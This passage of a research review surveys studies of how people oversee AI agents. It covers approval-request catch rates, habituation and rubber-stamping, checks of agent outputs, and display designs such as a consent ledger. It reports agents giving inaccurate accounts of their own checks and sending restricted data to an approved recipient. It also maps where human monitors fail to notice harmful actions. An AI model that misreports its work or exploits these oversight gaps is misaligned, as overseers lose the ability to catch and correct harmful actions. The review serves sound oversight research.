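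The model also treats the stages as independent, but people who read further are probably better at recognising danger. Suppose half of approvers reach the danger 80% of the time and, when they reach it, recognise it 90% of the time. The other half reach it 20% of the time and then recognise it 50% of the time. Both groups deny 80% of the requests in which they recognise danger. Multiplying the averages for each stage gives a catch rate of 28%, but the true rate is 33%.

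It also assumes that the danger is somewhere in the request. If a command only names a stored script, even a perfect reader may find no sign of danger in it.

### What experiments on agents have measured

For agent requests, the approval experiments described so far measured only the final decision. Their catch rates combine all three stages, and very different approvers can produce the same one. These invented approvers would all catch about 17% of dangerous one-line commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions:

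| | Reads the command | Recognises the danger | Denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom reads | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Lacks knowledge | 100% | 21% | 80% |
| Reluctant to object | 100% | 70% | 24% |

Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed admitted to skimming requests or approving by default, which is some evidence about the first stage. But people are poor judges of where they have looked, so we can only infer from research on medical images and code review how many approvers stop before reaching a danger and how many read it without recognising it.

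Researchers could tell the stages apart without an eye tracker. They could show some approvers a script with a dangerous command near the top and others the same command near the end, record how far each person scrolled, and ask immediately after each decision what the script would have done. An approver who never scrolled to the command stopped too early. One who scrolled past it but can't describe it probably read it without recognising it. One who approved it and then describes it correctly knew what they were allowing.

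## Do people check long agent outputs or wave them through?

A person who lets an agent work without asking permission still has to judge what it produces. The output may be an answer to a research question, a few hundred lines of code or a medical note, and it often comes with a log of the agent's steps. Unlike the approval experiments, some experiments on these longer outputs recorded what people did before they accepted the result.

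### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and followed them in the agent's standard log. The log shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Participants working with the agent got ten of the twelve completed attempts wrong.

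The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The ten failures therefore reflect the agent's limits as well as the participants' attention, since a person who spotted an error still had to get it corrected. For example, two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, but it didn't give both of them the residents' prices they asked for.

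Some participants missed errors even though they read the log. In an easier task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the log that the shopping cart contained three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Others saw a problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Three shorter displays

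Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" display gave a written answer with links to supporting screenshots. A "specification" display listed the conditions a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

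Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each display. Two of the three answers per display were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each display was tested with different questions, and the specification's questions may have been easier. Each display also had only about 23 judgments of wrong answers, so even the gap between 39% and 65% could be due to chance. People spent a third longer with the specification and went back to the full log more often, so the extra checking may have helped more than the list did.

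### Why a sensible process was persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others were reassured simply because the display contained evidence.

A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right if the agent nearly always has one. An agent can choose the right website, open the right page and copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of that run would look the same as one of a successful run. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and it follows a sensible plan for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise a person's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 53%. Checking the price is much more informative. If the check passes for 95% of right answers and 10%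 of wrong ones, a pass raises confidence from 50% to 90%.

Participants usually checked whether they would have taken the same steps. This catches bad plans, but the agent made many of its errors while carrying out a good one.

A log of actions also leaves out what the agent failed to do. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although the heading was visible. To catch this error from the log, a reader would have had to notice the missing step. One participant complained that they could check only "by the path they go through", when other sources might have given a different answer.

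For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard log for four and the new display for the other four. The last column gives the difference between the displays in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with its 95% confidence interval.

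| | Standard log | New display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy differed slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the standard log and none with the new display. The time saving is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

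The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the standard log, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6), so low confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new display, confidence was about the same whether the answer was right (4.7) or wrong (4.8). This finding rests on only 11 accepted wrong answers per display, and the interval barely excludes zero.

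The new display may have caused false confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers marked requirements as met based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported checking something. Participants who trusted the tick were therefore relying on the agent's assessment of its own work.

### People who checked and still missed

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced people's checks in more detail in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two its code passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

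Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of those 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, so most of the 43 misses came after some extra check.

| What happened before the miss | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
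| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, while asking the agent to "check" the code might not.

In the three-stage model of approval, a person has to reach a danger, recognise it and act. Here, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases (49%), recognised the defect in 30 of those (86%), and fixed it in 26 of those (87%). They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Most failures came at the first stage, as with the invented approver who stopped reading before line 30, but the typical participant had kept working and looked in the wrong place.

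The agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, so rarity can't explain why people missed the defects. Lack of skill explains some of the misses. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

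Learning about earlier failures seems to have helped. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

A visible failure may have a much shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most a hint that one success can restore misplaced trust.

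### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites steer visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by ticking a data-sharing box in advance. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one such manipulation. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, doing the other eight. Letting a recording run counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

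Averaged over the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent. Their scores improved in ten tasks, got worse in two, and were 100% either way in the other four. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, which includes those four.

Some of the overseers' success was due to the agent. In the researchers' earlier tests without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers scored 98% on average for those 11. The other five are closer to an approval request, since the outcome depended most on the person. Overseers avoided 54% of these, compared with 33% for people working alone.

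Oversight still helped, apparently because participants were cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, which protected them from manipulations they hadn't identified. Caution didn't help when the harmful step looked normal. On a website that misled visitors into thinking they had to register, 25% of overseers avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. Only about 11 people met each manipulation in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

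Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention to what it was doing. Several participants looked only at the product it had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small, and overseers had less to notice because a recording shows only what the agent opened. But someone supervising a real agent has the same restricted view unless they visit the website themselves.

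### Errors in AI-written medical notes

Doctors increasingly review and sign medical notes drafted by AI scribes that listen to their consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes from three commercial products and found verified errors in 28% to 97% of them, depending on how strict the standard was. The same team's companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

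Those are errors in the drafts, so they don't show how many a doctor would correct. Planting errors and counting how many doctors catch is the most direct test. The closest result comes from AI-drafted messages to patients, which are shorter than most notes. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in the companion paper, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught missing information and false statements at about the same rate.

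Studies of AI scribes in ordinary use provide little evidence on whether people check the output, because they measure how much time and effort the software saves, as *From authoring to editing* points out. A more relevant trial at NYU Langone Health in New York used AI to draft summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI's text than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The AI's drafts could have needed less editing because they were well written, but that wouldn't explain why they contained more errors.

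Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors are misheard words that look wrong in context, whereas an examination invented by an AI scribe can read as smoothly as a real one.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

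Automation bias can occur even when the output is short. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had only one short suggestion to check against each image. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes the bias worse.

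### Code reviewers who approve more over time

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records from public software projects to follow 400 reviewers for up to seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten sets of changes by coding agents, and together they completed 11,429 reviews.

| | A reviewer's first tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
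|---|---|---|
| Approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict. In the later half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers approved more and 28% approved less.

In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. If people had simply tired of reviewing, both rates should have risen. However, this comparison covers reviewers as a group and doesn't track how each person treated the two kinds of code.

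Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as closely as before, whereas comments fell by 22%.

But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers have less to say about code they approve. If approvals never came with comments and other reviews kept the same average number, the rise in approval alone would reduce comments by 20%, almost the whole decline, even if everyone read just as carefully. Approvals sometimes carry comments, so the true effect is probably smaller, but the study doesn't separate this effect from a loss of attention.

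The researchers also had no measure of code quality. All four agents they analysed individually received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more changes if the code improves. The typical size of a change stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the work got easier, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. In a statistical model, reviewers' experience rather than the date accounted for the trend, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers were also seeing newer versions of the agents as they gained experience.

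Waiting times don't show whether people check the outputs either. The median time between an agent submitting its changes and a person reviewing them rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time the changes spent in a queue, so a reviewer who responded after 13 hours may have spent ten minutes or ten seconds reading.

Even in their last tenth of code reviews, people withheld approval 57.6% of the time, which suggests they weren't waving everything through. By comparison, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure and 97% according to its August figure. Code review and permission rates aren't strictly comparable, because a reviewer may comment on the same changes several times before approving them.

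### What would prove rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. To demonstrate it, researchers need outputs with known errors, because approving sound work is correct even if the person barely looked at it. They also need a record of what the person examined, since people can look carefully and still miss an error. To show that habituation causes rubber-stamping, they would have to find that the same people examine less as they gain experience, while the quality of the work stays constant.

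Dissanayake and colleagues' study best meets the first two requirements, and they found little rubber-stamping in the strict sense. Participants relied on the required tests alone in 6 of the 43 misses, or about one in seven. Adding the 23 cases in which people checked only in general terms raises the share to two-thirds. The rate of rubber-stamping therefore depends on whether asking an agent to check its own code counts as examining the code.

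People may take more care in a laboratory, where these participants wore eye-tracking glasses. In earlier interviews about everyday use, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and others admitted approving commands without examining them. These accounts make it likely that people rubber-stamp some requests, but they don't establish how often, or how much harm results.

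Grunde-McLaughlin et al. and Tang et al. also used known errors and watched people work, and both found people who paid attention to the wrong things. The code-review study covers months of ordinary work, unlike the experiments, but it had no known defects, so we can't tell from its figures whether a reviewer has stopped looking or has found less to object to.

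## What should an approval request show?

Even a careful approver can't judge some requests, such as `make clean && make`, because the evidence isn't on the screen. These requests have to show the evidence the approver needs.

### Requests that careful reading can't settle

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 public reports about agents and people's files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval requests that didn't tell the user enough. Some of those requests were too short to judge. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what's in the script.

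Other requests show everything and are still hard to judge. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked to run a dense one-line shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the substitution and searched for the result. The script's only effect was to change one word, which the request could have shown by giving the line before and after the change. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits a file in place. A user who accepted would have approved later edits of that kind in advance, without knowing which files they might change.

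The figure of 31 is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. People who post about lost files don't always describe the request they approved, so the true number may be higher. But some of these users might have approved the request even if it had been clearer.

The same reports suggest that people judge effects more easily than commands. Someone who doesn't realize that a command will delete their documents will usually notice once the documents are gone. In 83% of the reports that show when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. That percentage is probably too high, because people who never notice damage rarely report it.

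Researchers have proposed showing the user what a command does to files. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run a command but keeps the changes separate from the user's real files. The user then sees which files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens a sensitive file such as a private key.

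Salerno and colleagues conclude that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A raw command doesn't directly answer any of these questions, so an approval request should also show information that does.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the harmful changes were part of the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. The user would still have to recognise the harm in a list of changes, and after a long session people could stop reading the list before they reach the harmful change. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't preview the effect of a payment or an email.

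### An approved recipient and a forbidden attachment

A list of affected files doesn't reveal a violation that builds up over several actions, because the last action may change nothing unusual. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

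The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so even a full and accurate description of the action would look harmless.

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which supplies the missing history without making the approver find the two or three steps that matter in a log of everything the agent has done. It quotes the user's restriction word for word at the top and, below that, lists the file's history beside the exact action awaiting approval. Just above the buttons is a statement that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded steps that support the statement.

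The display shows the action's consequence, so the approver no longer has to reconstruct it from a log. The approver still has to compare the consequence with the restriction, because the display doesn't label the action a violation.

### Four displays compared

To test whether this helps, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four displays. The first had only a short description of the action, like a conventional approval request. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's restriction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence.

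Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's work with email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half the requests were harmful. Two-thirds of the harmful ones were cumulative violations, and in the rest the violation was visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient.

| Display | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median decision time |
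|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were less than half as frequent with the ledger as with the simplest display. Nearly three-quarters of that drop came from giving people more information, and the rest from arranging it better. Showing the exact details was alone associated with a drop of almost 12 percentage points and about seven more seconds per decision.

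The evidence for the arrangement is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference to safety. They estimated that it reduced approvals of harmless requests by 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 points to an increase of 7.5.

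The ledger's speed advantage has somewhat better support. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero. They also answered more questions about the action correctly (82% compared with 77%), but this difference could be due to chance. Participants rated their workload higher with the ledger and the log (43 or 44 for each) than with the short description (27).

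Restating the restriction may help less in real use. These volunteers were reviewing work for an imaginary user, and the two simpler displays left the restriction out. A developer who wrote the restriction an hour ago may remember it, though one reviewing the fortieth request of the day may not.

### Sharper judgment and greater readiness to deny

People who saw more information denied more harmful requests, but they also denied more harmless ones. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) distinguish better judgment from a general increase in suspicion.

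| Display | Catch rate | Harmless requests denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With each addition, sensitivity rose and the criterion fell. The next table estimates how much each change would have achieved by itself.

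| | Catch rate | Harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Short description, as measured | 45% | 8% |
| With the ledger's sensitivity only | 55% | 5% |
| With the ledger's criterion only | 67% | 21% |
| Ledger, as measured | 76% | 14% |

The improvement came more from approvers being readier to deny requests than from sharper judgment. The evidence for the greater readiness to deny is also stronger. If the decisions are treated as independent, the criterion fell by about four standard errors between the simplest display and the ledger, while sensitivity rose by just under two. But the same people made many of the decisions, so the real uncertainty in both changes is greater, and the gain in sensitivity could still be partly luck.

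The restriction at the top of the screen may have made people readier to deny requests by reminding them that something could be wrong. A long history also contains more details that might look suspicious. The extra suspicion was sensible in this experiment. When half of all requests are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion is zero. By that standard, people who saw the short description were far too reluctant to object, while people who used the ledger were close to ideal.

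The same shift could be a nuisance in ordinary work. An approver might deny 14% of harmless requests, while Claude Code users reject only 3% of all requests. At the median time per request, a developer who answered 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them with the ledger and 27 minutes with a short description. Most people wouldn't accept that for every file edit, so a display this detailed makes more sense for the few actions that could do serious or permanent harm.

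### Violations that run through several steps

The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a spreadsheet, charts them and puts the chart in a presentation. It would be true to say that the presentation "derives from customer records", but the approver couldn't tell from that whether anyone could still identify a customer from the chart. The researchers propose a small diagram of how the data moved, or a step-by-step explanation.

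People approved 23% of these violations, which was about the same as the ledger's overall rate and lower than the log's, so the results don't show that these violations were especially hard to catch. With only 30 decisions per display, a real difference of 20 points in either direction could have been missed by chance, so the ledger may have helped here as much as it did elsewhere. The ledger seemed to help in the longest tasks, which had 12 steps. In those tasks, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the ledger, compared with 20 of 60 with the log.

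### When the summary is wrong

Every consequence statement participants read was correct. In real use, software would have to work out the consequence, and it would sometimes get it wrong. An approver who relied on a wrong statement might approve a harmful action more confidently than with no statement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a hint of this with their display of finished answers, which repeated the agent's mistaken claims.

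The ledger avoids that mistake because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. A separate program, the monitor, records each action and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In tests without human participants, Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor 120 harmful requests. It recognised 107 of them, missed seven, and reported incomplete evidence for the other six. It also raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless requests.

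These failures could cancel the ledger's advantage. Suppose people caught 75.8% of the harmful requests the monitor recognised and approved all the others. They would catch 0.892 × 75.8%, or 67.6%, of all harmful requests, almost the same share as with the plain log. This is a worst case, since some people would become suspicious when the monitor reported that it lacked evidence, and others would notice an error in the statement. But the monitor had a complete record in these tests. When the researchers removed part of it, the number of cumulative violations the monitor recognised fell from 69 to 51 of 80.

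The links to the supporting steps are meant to protect approvers from false statements, but they help only people who open them, and someone in a hurry may treat the existence of a link as proof. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment that uses deliberately wrong summaries to measure how often approvers notice the errors.

Software that can recognise and describe a violation could also block the action. When the researchers tested this with two small AI models as agents, blocking reduced the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The researchers would leave clear cases to the software and send people the uncertain ones, noting what evidence is missing. Those requests would be harder to judge than the ones in the four-display experiment, where the evidence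 was always complete.

### Warnings that survive repetition

Twelve requests are too few for people to get fully used to a display. Older research on computer warnings tested what happens when people see the same box repeatedly.

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tried several ways of drawing people's attention to the most important part of a dialog box. Some were purely visual, such as highlighting the text in contrasting colours. Others disabled the "yes" button until the person had waited or done something with the text, such as retyping it.

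In the first experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games were asked to install software. Some saw Microsoft named as the publisher, and others saw a misspelling of it. In a later experiment, different people dismissed an identical box as many times as they could in a few minutes. A line of irrelevant text in the box then changed to an instruction to press "no". The last column gives the share who followed that instruction the first time it appeared.

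| Dialog box | Installed, correct publisher | Installed, misspelt publisher | Noticed the changed text after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Contrasting colours | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Retyping the text | 60% | 32% | 74% |

With the plain box, the misspelt name made almost no difference to how many people installed the software (d′ of about 0.1). The three other versions raised d′ to between 0.6 and 0.7 while barely changing how many people installed the genuine software, so people were judging better and not just refusing more often.

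Colour worked well on people seeing the box for the first time, but was almost useless after many repetitions. People saw more of the plain and coloured boxes in the same period because they could dismiss them faster, but that doesn't explain the result. Among people who saw only 22 boxes before the change, no more than 20% noticed it in either version.

The advantage of waiting and retyping may be somewhat inflated. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that people who found these boxes annoying had more reason to look for a way to avoid them, and the changed text offered one. The task also posed no risk to anyone's computer.

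A longer wait isn't necessarily better. In another experiment, the researchers asked people to grant a game either a minor permission or access to all their files. When the wait increased from five seconds to ten, the share who granted full access fell from 27% to 19%, and the share who granted the minor permission fell from 36% to 24%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the longer wait made people less likely to approve a request regardless of its risk.

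Making people interact with the important text seems to stay effective longest. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, measured the effect of repetition by adding groups that saw only a few repetitions. With a plain dialog box, the share of people who responded to a change fell to a third of its earlier level after many repetitions. Some of the attention-drawing features also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

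An agent could ask the approver to type the name of the folder that a command would delete. But this helps only if the typed text reveals the danger. An approver who typed "report.csv" would learn nothing about the invoice rows in that file.

A less demanding remedy is to keep changing how a warning looks. In a three-week experiment, 102 students chose phone apps from an online store and were told to refuse four risky permissions, such as one to delete their photos. At first they refused 87% of the apps that asked for these. By the end, students who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, concludes that even varied warnings eventually lose their effect. It also describes a study in which a wait of a few seconds before people could click a link made them less susceptible to phishing but slowed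 their work.

People may pay less attention to a dangerous request after dealing with many harmless ones. *The Fog of Warnings* describes a 2019 experiment by Vance, Eargle and colleagues in which 600 people sorted pictures on what appeared to be real websites. About half saw a security warning after the first picture, and the others saw it after dismissing 14 routine notices. The second group paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, although they had never seen it before. The effect was stronger when the warning looked like the notices. The researchers also tested whether tiredness was the cause and concluded that it wasn't.

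Coding agents typically show the same approval box for running a test and for deleting a shared folder. A different layout for irreversible actions should therefore help, as long as it appears rarely enough to stay unfamiliar.

In the experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues found that interrupting the work with an alert helped mainly when people could easily check the problem.

### Displays for rare dangers

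Nobody has tested any of the four displays in a setting where harmful requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professional approvers who rarely see violations may behave differently from the volunteers in their study, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. There is little other research to draw on. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only three rely on a person to decide whether an action complies with the rules.

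When danger is rare, people mainly raise their criterion for denying a request, whereas much of the ledger's benefit came from lowering it. The table's middle column assumes that rarity raises everyone's criterion by 1, so people with the ledger are still readier to deny than people with a short description. The last column assumes that people expect so little danger that they are equally reluctant to deny whichever display they use, which leaves only the ledger's gain in sensitivity.

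| Display | Catch rate when half of requests are harmful | When rare, if the ledger still makes people readier to deny | When rare, if it no longer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 13% | 13% |
| Ledger | 76% | 38% | 19% |

The increase of 1 is an assumption, although it happens to bring the short description close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured. The ledger would triple the catch rate in one case and add six percentage points in the other.

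An experiment that gave each person one harmful request among many harmless ones could distinguish these outcomes. It would need about 45 people per display to have a good chance of detecting the larger gain, and more than 500 per display to detect the smaller one.

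## Do remedies from radiology and baggage screening help?

A better display can show an approver the danger, but people who rarely encounter danger still need strong evidence before they object. Psychologists have spent two decades trying to reduce that reluctance in people who search images. Many of their remedies have failed, and several others led people to catch more targets but also raise more false alarms.

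### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping volunteers find rare targets, such as having them search in pairs or making them answer more slowly. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was interrupting the search with periods when targets were common.

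In the procedure that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. At ten points the researchers inserted a burst of 40 bags, half of them with a target, and gave feedback on each one. The share of targets that volunteers missed was then no higher in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. They raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion for reporting a target.

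Two later studies, one of cytologists and one of airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. This may be because rarity had already lowered sensitivity in those tasks, so the bursts had a loss to reduce.

The method takes a lot of extra work. It added 400 bags to every 1,000, and the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. For an approver, the equivalent would be a drill of 40 practice requests for every 100 real ones. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically spent 16 seconds on a short request, and at that pace each drill would take about 11 minutes.

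Drills might also affect approvers less than they affected the volunteers. Caruso and colleagues suggest that bursts work because people who get feedback only during a burst use it to estimate how common targets are overall. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless requests already has better evidence of how rare dangerous ones are. But bursts did shift the criterion of cytologists, who already knew from their work that abnormal cells are rare.

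### Planted threats

A burst of extra displays interrupts people's work, so Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried scattering extra targets through the work instead. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did the task once without help and once with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Some students got the extra displays in a single burst, and others got them one at a time during the task, each containing a T. Both methods raised detection by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

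In a version with eye tracking, 32 students looked for either a T or an O, and planting targets raised their catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. They didn't inspect more items, but they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

Becker and colleagues interpret the steady false-alarm rate as a sign of better discrimination. But when people raise so few false alarms, it is hard to see whether they have lowered their criterion, meaning they have become readier to answer "present". If the students' false-alarm rate was 1%, a lower criterion alone could have produced the whole gain while raising that rate to only 1.8%, about one more false alarm per student. The eye movements are stronger evidence of better discrimination, because a lower criterion wouldn't direct people's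 eyes to the right shapes.

Planting helped only with the targets that the researchers planted. When 160 students searched for both letters, they improved more at finding a letter when a larger share of the planted displays contained it, and they didn't improve at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. In a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, including one tool frequently helped people find a rare tool, but including a water bottle in 44% of the bags didn't help them find a gun in 1%. A company that tests its approvers with planted file deletions therefore shouldn't expect them to catch more leaked passwords.

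Airports in many countries already use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag and tells the screener it was a test once they spot it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The students' results suggest that the planted images might also help screeners find real threats of the same kinds, but this may not carry over to homemade bombs, which vary far more than a letter T.

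For approvers, a planted threat would be a dangerous request that the software never carries out, followed by a notice that it was a test. Anthropic planted one such request per tester to measure the catch rate, but didn't examine whether planting more would raise it. If an approver answers 100 requests a day and 0.5% of them are dangerous, 11 planted requests a day would raise the dangerous share to about 10% and take about three minutes to answer.

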